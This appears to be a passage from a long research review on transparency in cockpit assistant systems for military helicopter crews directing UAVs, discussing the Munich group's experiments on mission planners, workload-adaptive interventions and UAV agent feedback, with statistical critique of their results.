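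If awareness scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.6 means that about 95 per cent of those with the transparent display would be above the average for the plainer one, compared with about 70 per cent for a d of 0.5.

The awareness result has a larger effect size than the response-time result but, under low assistance, a higher p-value. This can happen when people change by very different amounts. Some participants probably gained a lot of awareness from the transparent display and others little, while gains in speed were more even. A designer would want to know who gained little, and whether they hadn't read the added information or already knew the answers.

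The exact size of the benefit is also uncertain. In a two-sided paired t-test with ten or more people, a p-value of .008 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval (a range of plausible values) from about 0.3 to 1.7 times the measured difference. Under low assistance, that means a d between about 0.5 and 2.7. The gain in speed under high assistance could be close to zero. A common correction for testing the same measure twice lowers the significance threshold to .025, which the awareness results would meet but the speed result, at .036, would not.

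The effect on awareness looks slightly larger under low assistance than under high assistance, but the researchers report no test of that difference, and it is small relative to the margin of error. The experiment compared only two displays, so it cannot show whether the reasons, the predictions or the uncertainties contributed most to the effect. The rise at the projection level makes the predictions a likely cause, but a commander can also foresee more after learning why the planner acted.

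### Whether the awareness test rewarded reading

Participants answered the awareness questions from memory. The researchers concluded that transparency had improved people's perception, comprehension and projection "of the agent's interventions". If the questions were about those interventions, some of the answers may have appeared only on the transparent display. Participants with the plainer display would then have had to guess the planner's next step, which the others could have read on their screens.

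To see how much this could matter, suppose a test has twelve questions. Eight are about facts that both displays show, such as a UAV's position, and four are about facts that only the transparent display shows. A participant gets six of the eight shared questions right with either display. On the other four, they guess one correctly with the plainer display and remember three with the transparent one. Their total rises from 7 to 9 out of 12, or from 58 to 75 per cent. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference is a d of about 1.7, slightly more than the experiment found, even though the participant knows no more about the UAVs than with the plainer display.

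The published figures don't rule this out, because they don't separate questions by where the answers appeared. The large rise at the projection level fits this objection, since the planner's next step is hard to work out without being told, but a real improvement in foresight would also produce that rise.

The result has some value even if the objection is right. The display is meant to tell people what the planner is doing, but they can overlook or forget what it shows. In the ground-vehicle experiment by Boyce and colleagues, students who saw the vehicle's reasoning and predictions did not score significantly higher on awareness. The Munich participants did take in the added information and could recall it, while also answering the planner's proposals.

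Testing the larger claim, that transparency improved participants' awareness of the mission as a whole, requires different questions. Questions about facts that both displays show would reveal whether reading about the planner had drawn attention away from the UAVs or the terrain. Roth and Schulte used a similar task in their later experiment on requests from other units, where pilots marked the UAVs' positions on an empty map. Researchers could also ask something that neither display answers directly, such as whether the detour would still be safe if the launcher moved two kilometres south. To answer, a participant would have to combine the planner's reason with the map, which is closer to understanding than to recall.

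In their review, Van de Merwe and colleagues report that the helicopter study measured situation awareness with both SAGAT, which tests people's knowledge during pauses in the simulation, and the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which people rate their own awareness. Transparency raised the SAGAT scores but had no effect on the SART ratings. The reviewers suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than awareness itself.

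That may be right, but SART also subtracts the demands of the situation, so a display that improved understanding but felt more demanding could leave the total unchanged. Participants may also have learned more about the planner without feeling that they had a better picture of the mission. The reviewers drew no general conclusion about awareness from this study. Of the six experiments in which people responded to an agent's proposals, it was the only one that measured awareness, and its two measures gave different results.

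### Faster answers at the same accuracy

Participants responded faster and their accuracy stayed the same, which the researchers took as an improvement in performance. The transparent display gave them more to read, so they must have saved time elsewhere, perhaps because they no longer had to search the map for the event that had prompted a proposal. However, among the experiments with proposals that van de Merwe and colleagues compared on response time, responses with more transparency were faster in two, slower in one and no different in one.

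An effect size does not show how many seconds the participants saved. If the standard deviation was six seconds, a d of 0.529 would mean a saving of about three seconds. Three seconds matters little when a threat is two minutes away, but the savings could add up over a mission with many proposals.

Accuracy rose, but not significantly. This also does not establish "constant accuracy" between the two displays, because a study with a small group could miss a useful improvement or a harmful decline. The rise is at least reassuring, since people who had worked faster only by taking less care would normally have become less accurate.

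Overall accuracy can stay the same even when the kind of mistake changes. Suppose participants receive 20 proposals, 16 valid and 4 invalid. With the plainer display, they accept 14 of the valid proposals and reject 3 of the invalid ones, for 17 correct responses. With the transparent display, they accept all 16 valid proposals but reject only 1 invalid one, again for 17. They may well respond faster, because accepting a proposal is easier than looking for a fault in it. But they accept three invalid proposals instead of one, and in a helicopter mission, accepting an unsafe route may do far more harm than rejecting a good one.

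The published results don't show that this happened. In three other experiments in the review, people with a more transparent display became better at both accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones. But the review also includes evidence of how the bad outcome could happen. Airline pilots who had to check landing sites proposed by a flight planner did less checking when the planner was more transparent. They may have checked less because the display had already given them what they needed, which would be efficient, or because the stated reasons merely sounded convincing, which would be careless.

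How much a display helps also depends on the type of error. The participants looked for violations of constraints they already knew. A display of the planner's intentions and predictions can make these easier to spot, for instance by showing that a UAV's predicted arrival time is after a deadline. It helps less when the planner's information is out of date, as with the launcher that artillery had already destroyed. The published descriptions of the task do not mention errors of that kind.

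### Workload and trust

Participants reported low workload in all four conditions, and transparency did not change it. The researchers assumed that the effort of reading the additional information had cancelled out the effort it saved in working out what the planner was doing. Both effects are plausible. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* describes a robot that spares people from guessing by telling them the cause of an abnormal situation on the road, but also warns that long explanations and complex animations take mental effort to process.

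The faster responses fit the researchers' assumption, because participants evidently saved time somewhere, but people can work harder for a shorter period. The ratings would look the same if both effects were too small to notice, or if the work was so easy that participants had plenty of attention left for reading.

Eye tracking could help separate these explanations by recording how long people look at the added symbols and how long they search the rest of the map. Other eye-tracking experiments have had mixed results. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe one in which people looked longer at the display when it showed more about the agent, and another in which transparency made no difference.

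The low workload also limits what the experiment can show about use in a cockpit. At a critical moment in a mission, a few more symbols may distract the commander, or they may save a map search that the commander has no time for. Ratings from people who had attention to spare cannot show which effect is stronger. Finding out would require comparing the two displays while participants were busy, for instance with radio calls and pictures from the UAVs.

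Trust did not change significantly either. The researchers suggested that the display communicated abstractly, which people might see as machine-like and therefore trust less. In the 2020 paper, which also covers the associate system, Roth and colleagues reported that participants attributed more human-like characteristics to the more transparent agent.

A simpler explanation for the planning result is that participants had no obvious reason to trust the planner more overall, because the transparent display described its proposals more fully without improving them. A general questionnaire could also miss trust that rose for good proposals and fell for bad ones.

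*Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Chen, 2021) summarizes research based on the SAT model. In that research, perceived trust tends to rise with transparency, though an agent's reliability may matter more. Chen also warns that information about projections may lead people to trust an unreliable agent too much. The Munich participants gained most at the projection level. A predicted landing time of 14:23 looks equally precise whether or not the planner has correct information about the enemy.

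## An assistant that says why it is stepping in

A commander can turn down a proposal from the planner, but the associate system can also change something before anyone has answered. The crew then needs to know what changed, why the software acted at that moment, and whether the task is still theirs.

The Munich group designed the system to leave the crew undisturbed for as long as possible and to take over a task only as a last resort. To do this, it has to estimate what each pilot is doing and how much more work each could handle.

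### From a glance to a workload estimate

Like the planner, the associate system tracks gaze and control inputs, but it also uses speech recognition to pick up what the pilots say. It treats each observation as partial evidence that the pilots are doing one of a long list of tasks, such as checking the radio or flying low over hostile ground. It combines the evidence using a simplified form of Dempster-Shafer theory, in which an observation can partly support a conclusion without the remaining doubt counting as evidence against it.

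Suppose a look at the planned route gives 0.4 support to the idea that the commander is planning, and a press of a map button gives 0.3. (The figures are invented.) The combined support is

1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.58.

The system counts a task as part of a pilot's current activity when its support exceeds 0.5, so neither clue would have been enough alone. The remaining 0.42 is only the share that the evidence leaves undecided. The method can miss purely mental work, because a commander who works out a new route while looking out of the window gives the sensors almost nothing to detect.

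The software then estimates workload. For every task, it stores eight numbers for how heavily the task draws on different mental resources, such as taking in spatial information by eye, listening to speech or using the hands. Tasks are harder to combine when they need the same resource, and the software accounts for this using a table of conflicts from the psychologist Christopher Wickens.

In a simplified example, again with invented numbers, taking off scores 4, while finding the helicopter's position on a map and listening to a radio message score 3 each. Combining the take-off with either task gives 7 before the table's additions. The table adds 3 for the take-off and the map, because both need the eyes and spatial thinking, but only 1 for the take-off and the radio. If overload begins at 9, the first pair is too much, at 10, and the second is manageable, at 8.

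The software also predicts workload peaks, which are periods when workload exceeds the limit. It breaks the mission plan into small tasks, places them on a timeline and repeats the calculation for each coming moment. It can intervene when it predicts a peak, when a task is overdue or when there is a sudden event, such as a new threat or a failure in the helicopter.

Brand and Schulte argue that a system has to know which tasks are causing an overload in order to relieve the right one. The same knowledge could help it explain to the pilot why it is stepping in. The associate system's calculation identifies the neglected task and the tasks competing with it, while a device that measured only heart rate could report no more than that the pilot was overloaded.

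### Four responses to one problem

When the software finds a problem, it checks whether the crew is already dealing with it. If not, it runs a simulation to see whether they could handle it on top of their other tasks. Its response depends on the result and on how great the danger is.

| State of the crew | What the system does | What the crew sees or hears |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on the problem | Stays silent | Nothing |
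| Not working on it, but able to | Directs attention | A dialog box, with the related objects highlighted on the display |
| Too busy to take it on | Simplifies the job | A button that carries out a proposed solution, or more help from another program such as the planner |
| Too busy, and the risk is high or extreme | Takes over the task | A synthetic voice naming the task, and an entry in a list of tasks taken over |

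One case from the simulator shows the two middle steps. A pilot flying low over possibly hostile ground had switched on the landing lights by mistake while working through a checklist. The system drew attention to the lights, explained the problem in a dialog box and, because low flying left the pilot little spare capacity, offered to switch the lights off. The pilot accepted with a button on the control stick, and the voice confirmed the change. Afterwards the pilot said that the text in the dialog box had made it easy to understand the problem and how it could have arisen.

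### The task the commander forgot

In the case of the forgotten scouting task, mentioned earlier, the assistant went as far as taking over. The commander was busy with one UAV's reconnaissance of a route and did not assign a UAV to scout the next leg of the helicopter's own route, which lay directly ahead. To fix the omission, the commander would have had to plan and study reconnaissance results at the same time, and the system predicted that this would cause a workload peak almost at once.

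The associate system therefore had the mission planner propose the missing reconnaissance task in a dialog box on the map display. Because the task was urgent and critical, the system then accepted the proposal itself. The commander later rated this as very helpful and appropriate for a risky situation with little time.

The voice and the list are meant to report such a takeover, but the cockpit gave no advance notice of interventions, so a commander could learn of this one only when it was under way. That hardly matters for a forgotten landing light, but UAVs are scarce, and one sent to scout the next leg is not available for other tasks.

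The most useful message to the commander would have been the earliest and shortest one, that no UAV is due to scout the next leg. Suppose the helicopter is ten kilometres from that leg, or three minutes away at 200 kilometres an hour, and a UAV needs two minutes to get there and search it. Somebody has to assign the task within the next minute. During that minute, the display could show that the leg has no UAV assigned, which UAV the system intends to use and when it will act. A commander with a moment to spare could then assign a different UAV or stop the change.

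When the assistant takes over, the commander needs to hear which UAV is now going where and what it has stopped doing. The reasons can wait until the workload peak has passed. Explaining the competing demands on visual attention during the peak would add to the load that prompted the intervention, but two minutes later the same explanation would help the commander judge whether the system had assessed the situation correctly.

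However, advance notice conflicts with the rule of restraint. A system that waits as long as possible for the crew to notice their own mistake uses up the time in which it could have warned them. Always warning early would preserve that time but would produce many messages about things the crew was just about to do.

The software also cannot tell whether the commander has forgotten a task. It detects only that the task is missing and finds no sign that anyone is working on it. A commander who had heard on the radio that friendly troops had just driven along the next leg might have left it unscouted on purpose, and the sensors would have recorded much the same behaviour. "No UAV is due to scout this leg" would be true in either case, unlike "You forgot to scout this leg". The commander can also more easily correct an announcement that reports only what the software has detected.

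### Announcements modelled on a human crew member

Human crews handle this problem by talking. A co-pilot who says "I'll do the landing checklist" tells the other pilot what will happen and who will do it. Brand, Ebersoldt and colleagues (2018), in *Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent*, applied this idea to the associate system. They were concerned that people might never form a stable picture of an assistant that keeps changing how much it helps. So they had it communicate in a more human-like way and give more information about its behaviour, then tested the effect with people in the loop.

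Situation awareness improved, and participants also rated the assistant as more intelligent and more human-like in other respects. The abstract does not give the size of these gains or the number of participants, so the experiment is evidence of an improvement but cannot show how much a crew would benefit.

Roth and colleagues studied a similar topic in the part of their 2020 paper on system management (jobs such as configuring the helicopter for landing), and their results were broadly consistent with the earlier ones. Brand and Schulte worked on both papers, so the second is better read as a continuation of the first than as independent confirmation.

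The ratings of the assistant as human-like contrast with the planning experiment, where trust did not change and the researchers suspected that the display was too abstract. It is unclear which part of the change was responsible, because the assistant in the 2018 experiment both disclosed more and did so in a more human way. People may have found it more intelligent because they could see sensible reasons for what it did, or because it communicated more like a colleague. To separate the two, researchers could give one group the announcements in human-like language and another the same facts as plain symbols.

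Perceived intelligence also does not measure calibrated reliance, since a crew with a high opinion of the assistant may check it less. As with the planner's proposals, a test of reliance would need to include some wrong interventions and count how often people reversed them. One such intervention would be a takeover that reassigns a UAV the commander was deliberately holding back.

Takeovers make even that count harder to interpret. The commander has to press a button to accept a planner's proposal, but accepts an action the associate system has already taken by doing nothing. A commander who missed the announcement would also do nothing, so researchers would have to check whether people had noticed the change before treating their inaction as agreement.

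### How pilots judged 45 interventions

The group tested the full associate system in the simulator campaign with four crews of military helicopter pilots. The crews carried troops, evacuated casualties and rescued people from hostile territory. Trained pilots rarely make mistakes under a normal workload, so the researchers packed the missions with sudden threats and changes of objective to produce mistakes the system could correct. The pilots found the flights very stressful but realistic, rating their realism 5.6 out of 7 on average.

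Brand and Schulte then examined 45 interventions in detail with the crews.

| The pilots' judgement | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| The type of help suited the situation | 93% |
| The intervention was useful | 87% |
| It put them under no time pressure | 87% |
| They felt supported | 84% |
| The timing was appropriate | 78% |
| They clearly understood the type of help | 78% |
| They had enough time to solve the problem | 67% |
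| The system did too little | 14% |
| The system took away too much work | 11% |

The pilots thought the type of help was right for the situation in about 42 of the 45 interventions (93 per cent), but they clearly understood which type it was in about 35 (78 per cent). In at least seven cases, then, they approved of the type of help without having clearly understood what it was. They may have judged those cases by the outcome, which is reasonable after the flight but impossible when a commander has to decide whether to let a change stand.

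A single case shows the same gap on a smaller scale. A heavily loaded helicopter was taking off from a landing zone as enemy troops approached from the south, and the pilot had to exceed the engines' normal continuous power limit. The pilot had not yet finished the after-take-off checklist, which includes switching on the helicopter's electronic defences. The system detected that the pilot was searching the map while flying the take-off, and completed the configuration automatically. The pilot gave it 6 out of 7 for support, timing and reasonableness, and 5 for how clear the intervention strategy was.

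According to Brand and Schulte, the system saved the helicopter from total loss several times, for example by lowering the landing gear at the last moment or by replanning the flight path shortly before the detection of a threat. It intervened in 37 kinds of task. No crews flew the same missions unaided, so it is unclear how many of these errors the pilots would have caught themselves, or whether having an assistant made them less careful. Still, landing with the wheels up is clearly an error, so the case for some help at such moments does not depend on questionnaires.

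The high share of useful interventions would probably not carry over to routine flying. Suppose the system catches nine errors in ten but also intervenes wrongly twice per mission because it misreads the crew. In a mission with ten errors, nine of its eleven interventions would be useful. In a quiet mission with one error, only about one in three would be. Pilots who had learned to trust the system in error-prone missions might start ignoring it in quiet ones, even though the software had not become worse.

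### Help that changes with the crew

Ordinary cockpit automation behaves the same way each time a pilot puts it in the same mode, so pilots learn it by repetition. The associate system may respond differently to the same forgotten task, depending on its estimate of how busy the crew is. It may do nothing, show a message, offer a button or take over. The crew cannot see that estimate, and people are often poor judges of their own workload. If the system assigns a commander's forgotten task on Monday, the commander may expect the same on Tuesday, when the estimate is slightly lower and the system only shows a dialog box.

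Most pilots in the campaign considered the system's behaviour transparent and comprehensible, but they rated its predictability lower. They thought more training might help, but doubted that a system that adapts to workload could ever be very predictable. A few times, a pilot and the system began the same task at the same time, because both need time between deciding to act and acting. The pilot then had to work out what had happened, which took time at a busy moment. The opposite error, in which each leaves the task to the other, could be more dangerous.

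Brand and Schulte concluded that the system should announce in advance how it and the crew will share the coming tasks. This would help with both errors and let the crew learn by comparing each announcement with how busy they felt. Designers could also make the system less adaptive by setting in advance who does the few tasks where a misunderstanding would be worst. A later US Army experiment varied another design choice, whether the pilot or the software starts a handover.

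A system can also adapt how much it explains. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) presents a model of how people's trust and workload change as they use a decision aid with low, medium or high transparency. In the model, people whose workload was already high were most likely to stay overloaded with high transparency and least likely with medium. The best amount of information depended on the person's state, the recommendation and past experience with the aid. This supports a short announcement when workload peaks and a fuller one later. But if the display also changes with the software's estimate of the crew's state, pilots have one more thing to predict. A missing explanation could mean that there was nothing to explain or that the software had classed them as too busy to read it.

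Measuring workload more directly doesn't remove the difficulty. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a guidance system for a simulated Black Hawk that uses infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the pilot's brain and estimates workload from it. A language model then adjusts the text, sounds and visual cues that guide the pilot through preflight tasks. Eight licensed pilots tried this system, an ordinary checklist, and a version that changed its cues at random. The random version is a control that shows whether adapting to the pilot helps more than variety alone.

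With the adaptive version, the pilots were in the best range of mental load more often, but only on the measure of memory load. They liked it and tended to finish faster, though not significantly. The researchers saw a real possibility that the comfort of being guided had made the pilots complacent, and that they had traded accuracy for speed. Pilots can rate an assistant highly while being careless in this way, which is another reason not to rely on the Munich pilots' approval alone.

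### Recognising goals and answering questions

The associate system compares the crew's behaviour with a mission plan, which can go out of date. If a pilot leaves the route to avoid a threat that is not in the system's data, the system may misclassify this sensible manoeuvre as neglect. Künzel and Schulte (2023), in *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance*, proposed that the assistant should infer what the pilot is now trying to do.

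Künzel and Schulte's software infers the pilot's goal by running a planner in reverse. For each goal the pilot might have, it works out a sensible course of action and compares it with what the pilot has done. Suppose a helicopter turns east. The turn lengthens a ten-minute flight to the landing zone to sixteen minutes, but it is on the shortest way to a refuelling point. Refuelling is then the more likely goal, unless the software has good evidence against it. The mathematical model they used allows for uncertainty about the surroundings and the course of the mission.

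After *Plan and Goal Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* (2024), the two presented an evaluation in Gothenburg in June 2025. It was about inferring the pilot's intent in helicopter operations, according to the publication list of Universität der Bundeswehr München. A month earlier, Karl Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte had presented an experimental evaluation of software that recognises a pilot's activity and is meant to account for switches between tasks. Both evaluations concern recognition, which well-timed help requires. Whether pilots notice when the software recognises the wrong goal is a separate question.

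*Development and Implementation of a Pilot Intent Recognition Model* (2025), by a group in China, addresses a narrower version of the problem. Its model compares a pilot's button presses with standard sequences of operations. Ten people with flight simulator experience tested the model on a mock-up of 46 cockpit buttons, including with interrupted and abnormal sequences. A match with a known procedure is easier to explain to a pilot than an inferred goal, because the display can show which steps matched. The method is less useful when a pilot improvises, such as when a commander deliberately leaves a leg unscouted.

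Better recognition could reduce mistaken interventions, but it also adds a hidden step that a crew may need to check. For example, the system might withhold a warning because it has inferred that the helicopter is going to refuel. A short line on the display, such as "assumed destination: refuelling point", would let the pilot correct the assumption before it affected anything else.

Crews can also make such corrections by speech. At a conference in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, Künzel, Tyler Shillig, Prakash Jamakatel and Schulte presented a dialogue system for helicopter pilots that uses a large language model. In principle, dialogue lets a commander ask why a UAV has changed course and skip unneeded explanations. But the commander has to notice the change before asking about it, so the assistant still has to announce when it takes over. Asking and listening also occupy the voice and ears, which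 the crew needs for the radio.

Tests of language models in related cockpit roles have mostly addressed other questions. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) describes a tool that searches tactical manuals and has a language model write an answer from the passages it finds. Three Brazilian fighter pilots rated three models' answers to five questions, with averages between 4.00 and 4.40 out of 5. They considered the relevance of the retrieved passages the main weakness. In civil aviation, CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes an EU-funded study in which 21 commercial pilots tried a cockpit assistant in September and October 2025. One of the study's questions was how much pilots need to know about the AI inside the assistant.

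A question about tactics can be answered from a tactical manual, but the answer to "why did you reassign my UAV?" is in the associate system's own calculations: the missing task, the predicted workload peak and the level of risk that allowed it to act. A language model that reported those entries would give the commander the actual reason. If it instead composed a plausible reason from general knowledge of helicopter missions, the answer might sound just as good, and the commander would have no time during a workload peak to check where it came from.

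## Following what the uninhabited aircraft are doing once they have their tasks

A commander who has sent out three UAVs can turn to other work until something goes wrong. If a missile launcher blocks one UAV's way, or the UAV's sensor fails, the commander has to find out what the UAV can still do and give it new orders. *Experimental Evaluation of Varying Feedback of a Cognitive Agent System* (Denk, Clauss and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people manage this better when the agent aboard the UAV reports more. *Agent Supervisory Control als Ansatz zur auftragsbasierten Delegation eines kognitiven Agenten* (Clauß, 2016), a dissertation by one of the same researchers, gives the full figures.

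### The same agent with basic and full feedback

Participants directed one simulated UAV from a ground station by giving it tasks. The agent planned the same way throughout, and only the information it sent back differed. With basic feedback, participants saw the UAV's position and flight path on a map. If the agent could not turn their orders into a workable plan, they saw a message that planning had failed. With full feedback, the message also gave the cause, such as an unreachable flight corridor. Participants could also see which of the UAV's capabilities were working and a list of the agent's planned steps, with pending steps in blue, the current one in green and finished ones in grey.

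The 14 participants were master's students in aerospace engineering in Munich, aged 21 to 27. Thirteen were officers, but none had special training in directing UAVs. Each flew two reconnaissance missions over an enemy-held island, one with each kind of feedback, and half had the basic feedback first. They also had to watch the camera images for vehicles behaving oddly, which kept them busy.

In both missions the experimenters made some orders impossible to carry out. In the first, the UAV lost its ability to recognise vehicles shortly before it was supposed to look for them along a coastal road. At the same time, a new missile site threatened an ammunition depot that the UAV was due to scout next. The participant had to drop both targets and send the UAV straight to a third, a suspected headquarters.

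| Average result | Basic feedback | Full feedback | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to enter the first orders | 34 s | 39 s | .588 |
| Clicks to enter the first orders | 29 | 38 | .554 |
| Time to re-plan in flight | 113 s | 50 s | .012 |
| Clicks to re-plan in flight | 68 | 23 | < .001 |
| Unworkable orders while re-planning | 2.2 | 0.6 | .002 |
| Awareness after re-planning (0–18) | 11.1 | 12.5 | .122 |
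| Workload after re-planning (0–100) | 39 | 38 | .946 |
| Trust in the agent (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.1 | .008 |

With full feedback, participants re-planned in less than half the time. Eight got the new orders right at the first attempt, which nobody did with basic feedback. The gains in time, clicks and errors largely reflect the same effect, because each unworkable order forced the participant to try again, which took more time and clicks. Clauß made 17 comparisons, so one or two could have been significant by chance. The results for clicks and errors would still be significant after a strict correction for this, but those for time and trust would not.

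Participants had practised only with full feedback, so in the basic version they lacked information they had just learned to use. Operators trained on the basic display might have coped better. The trust questionnaire is also hard to interpret, because its items included how informative, understandable and predictable the system was. A display with more information would tend to score higher on these even if people relied on the agent no more than before.

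Seven participants ran short of fuel with basic feedback and three with full feedback. Running short of fuel is the only measure of how well the whole mission went, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why the feedback helped in the air and not on the ground

Participants entered orders from a briefing before take-off, when nothing had failed yet. The agent probably had few failures to explain, so it seldom named a cause, the part of full feedback that seems most useful. Entering the orders also took little more than half a minute, so there was little time to save.

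In flight, the map showed the new missile site in both versions, but only the version with full feedback showed that vehicle recognition had failed. A participant with basic feedback could notice the missile site, drop the depot from the list and send the remaining orders. They would then read again that planning had failed, because the coastal road still required the broken capability, and would have to guess what to do next. Participants' workload ratings also rose from an average of 19 out of 100 after the first planning session to 38 after re-planning, so they had less attention to spare for working out the cause.

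On this reading, feedback helps when something unexpected has happened, whether before or after takeoff. Researchers could test this by closing a corridor while participants are still preparing the mission.

Full feedback did not significantly raise awareness, unlike the transparent display in the experiment with the mission planner. The questions here were about the current situation, whereas those in the planner experiment may have been about the planner's own interventions. Stating a cause may help people repair a plan without helping them understand the rest of the situation. With only 14 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

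In *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, Dudek and Schulte describe what a UAV's agent could usefully report at each stage of a task. They consider a fighter cockpit, where the situation can change within seconds.

| Stage | Possible feedback |
|---|---|
| The pilot specifies the task | A warning that the task is not feasible, with alternatives |
| The pilot assigns it to a UAV | A warning that it conflicts with the mission's objectives or with other tasks |
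| Before the UAV starts | The chain of actions it is going to carry out |
| While the UAV carries it out | The current action, the reasons for it, and any change in whether the UAV can still reach the goal |
| Afterwards | Success or failure, and the resources used |

Dudek and Schulte call the first two rows assistance, because they help the pilot correct a fault, and the other three transparency. A message that names the cause of a failed plan falls between the two, since it discloses part of the agent's reasoning but is valuable because it helps the operator fix the orders. Denk and colleagues varied the whole package at once, so the named cause alone might have produced the entire gain, and their experiment cannot show whether the running list of planned steps helped.

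### Changing a task while the UAV is carrying it out

Dudek and Schulte list a third kind of feedback, interaction, in which the pilot influences how a UAV does its task while the task is under way. A commander might want the UAV to follow the other bank of a river, for example, or keep its camera on one building.

Rudnick (2024), in *Variable Automationsgrade in der UAV-Missionsführung*, uses accidents to show that both too little and too much access to the automation can be dangerous. In 2016 a UAV on a test flight in Belgium briefly lost its radio link and went into an emergency mode, which the operators could not cancel after they regained contact. Because of a second software fault, the UAV did not head for its emergency landing point. It flew about 110 nautical miles south-west until it ran out of fuel and crashed in a field in northern France. The example of too much access is an airliner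 that crashed into the Florida Everglades in 1972. The crew had switched on the autopilot so they could deal with a faulty indicator, but someone touched the control column and disengaged the autopilot without noticing.

In *Experimental Evaluation of a Scalable Autonomy Concept for Cognitive Agents*, Rudnick and Schulte (2017) compared three forms of access to a small UAV's functions. German military personnel flew reconnaissance missions with the UAV, in simulation and in real flight. In the first form, they could only give it tasks. In the second, they could freely use all of its lower-level functions, down to entering single waypoints. The third, guided access, opened these functions only after the pilot had entered a task.

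The agent can identify the pilot's goal from the required task. Suppose a UAV is flying along a road and the pilot moves one of its waypoints two kilometres west. With free access, the software receives only a new pair of coordinates, which could mean that the pilot wants to avoid a threat, see a bridge from a better angle or abandon the road. With guided access, the pilot has already ordered the UAV to scout the road, and the agent has broken that order down into a plan with several layers of steps. The pilot is now changing one of those steps, so the agent can calculate that the camera will miss three kilometres of road, warn the pilot, and bring the UAV back to the road afterwards.

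By entering a task, the pilot tells the software what they intend, so transparency here runs from the pilot to the software. The Munich group's goal recognition software has to infer a helicopter pilot's goal from the way the pilot flies, and it can guess wrongly. Entering the task removes the need to guess but adds a step. That step may irritate a pilot who only wants to move a UAV out of the way quickly, and the agent will give bad advice if the pilot picks whichever task opens the controls fastest.

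Both forms with access to lower-level functions led to significantly better mission performance than tasks alone. Workload stayed at a normal level, and participants rated it slightly lower. People may find it easier to correct a detail themselves than to reword a task until the agent produces the route they want.

The main evidence for guided over free access is Rudnick's dissertation, which compared the two using a real UAV and a ground control station. Rudnick concluded that guided access contributes to better mission performance because it is flexible and helps avoid errors. Free access is just as flexible, so the advantage must come from the error checks. Rudnick also tried guided access with German military pilots in the helicopter simulator.

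### When a UAV stops reporting

All these displays depend on a radio link. Hills can block it when a helicopter flies low, and an enemy can jam it. Without the link, the cockpit software can only estimate where the UAV is and what it has done.

Suppose a UAV scouting a road at 150 kilometres an hour made its last report four minutes ago. It is now ten kilometres further along the road if it has kept to its plan, but if it has turned back or dodged a new threat, it could be anywhere within ten kilometres of its last reported position. A single map symbol at the estimated position is easy to read, but it looks as certain as a measured position unless the designer marks the difference. The task list can mislead in the same way. If "scout the road" turns grey when the UAV should have finished, the commander may take the helicopter along a road that nobody has checked.

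Carsten Meyer, Tobias Kreutz and Schulte studied how estimated mission data affect a mission commander's situation awareness while the link to the UAVs is down. They presented the work at an online conference in November 2021, according to the publication list of Universität der Bundeswehr München, which does not give the findings. The result of any such experiment will depend on what the UAVs do while out of contact. If they all keep to the plan, the estimates are right, and commanders who repeat them in an awareness test will score well. A fair test also needs UAVs that depart from the plan, to see whether commanders treat an estimated symbol more cautiously than a measured one.

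Commanders can make the estimates more reliable by deciding in advance what a UAV should do in various circumstances. *Conditional Behavior* (Meyer and Schulte, July 2021) presented a way to delegate tasks to uninhabited vehicles when the link is intermittent. For example, a commander might order a UAV to scout the road but turn back at the river if a missile site appears. If the UAV loses contact, the commander then knows it is probably in one of two places. This works only if the UAV follows its instructions. An estimate based on the emergency procedure of the UAV in Belgium would have put it at its emergency landing point while it was on its way to France.

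A link can also fail in part. For a flight demonstration on the university's grounds, Clauß put the agent aboard a small fixed-wing UAV that could send video from only part of the test area. The UAV recorded pictures and transmitted them later, while a separate, longer-range radio carried commands throughout. An operator may then have an up-to-date location for the UAV but pictures that are several minutes old. The display therefore gave the position of the UAV and its sensor when each still picture was recorded. Otherwise, an operator could easily assume that a vehicle in the picture is below the UAV now.

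### Shown, looked at and understood

Even with a perfect link, the commander may overlook a fact on the screen or fail to grasp what it means for the mission. Designers decide what a display shows, and an eye tracker can record what people look at, but their understanding can be judged only from their answers or actions.

In Clauß's experiment, participants with full feedback looked at the agent's messages and list of steps for only 2.6 per cent of the mission, or about half a minute of a flight of just over twenty minutes. With basic feedback the figure was 3.9 per cent, perhaps because each failed attempt brought up another message, though the difference was not significant. Participants made far fewer errors with full feedback, so a short look at the right moment was evidently enough. Gaze time alone would therefore have been a poor measure of whether they used the additional information.

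People made fewer errors, which shows that they used the information but not that they understood what was happening. Someone who reads that a corridor is unreachable can choose another without knowing why the first one closed or whether the second is about to close too. The awareness scores did not differ significantly, so they give no sign of deeper understanding.

The gaze figures are uncertain. The eye tracker reached the required accuracy for only half of the participants, and it discarded between 20 and 25 per cent of the measurements. Some participants moved out of its range, and others did not open their eyes wide enough. Simon Schwerd and Schulte later addressed the calibration problem with a method they presented in 2023. It uses a pilot's interactions with the cockpit to calibrate the tracker during the flight, since people normally look at a button when they press it.

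In January 2021 Schwerd and Schulte presented a more ambitious use of eye tracking, also recorded in the university's list. They wanted to measure how far an operator's situation awareness deviates from the current mission plan for several UAVs. For example, if the planner gives a UAV a new task at 14:05 and the commander last looked at that UAV's entry at 14:03, the commander probably still has the old task in mind. Software that detected this could point out only the change the commander has missed. The associate system already uses gaze to estimate what the crew is doing, and this would extend the method to estimating what they know.

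Such a measure is more reliable for showing that a commander is unaware of a change than for showing awareness. A commander who has neither looked at a change nor heard about it almost certainly does not know of it, but one who has looked may have been thinking about something else. If the software counts every glance as knowledge, it will not remind commanders who looked but took nothing in.

### How quickly pilots can find their own UAVs

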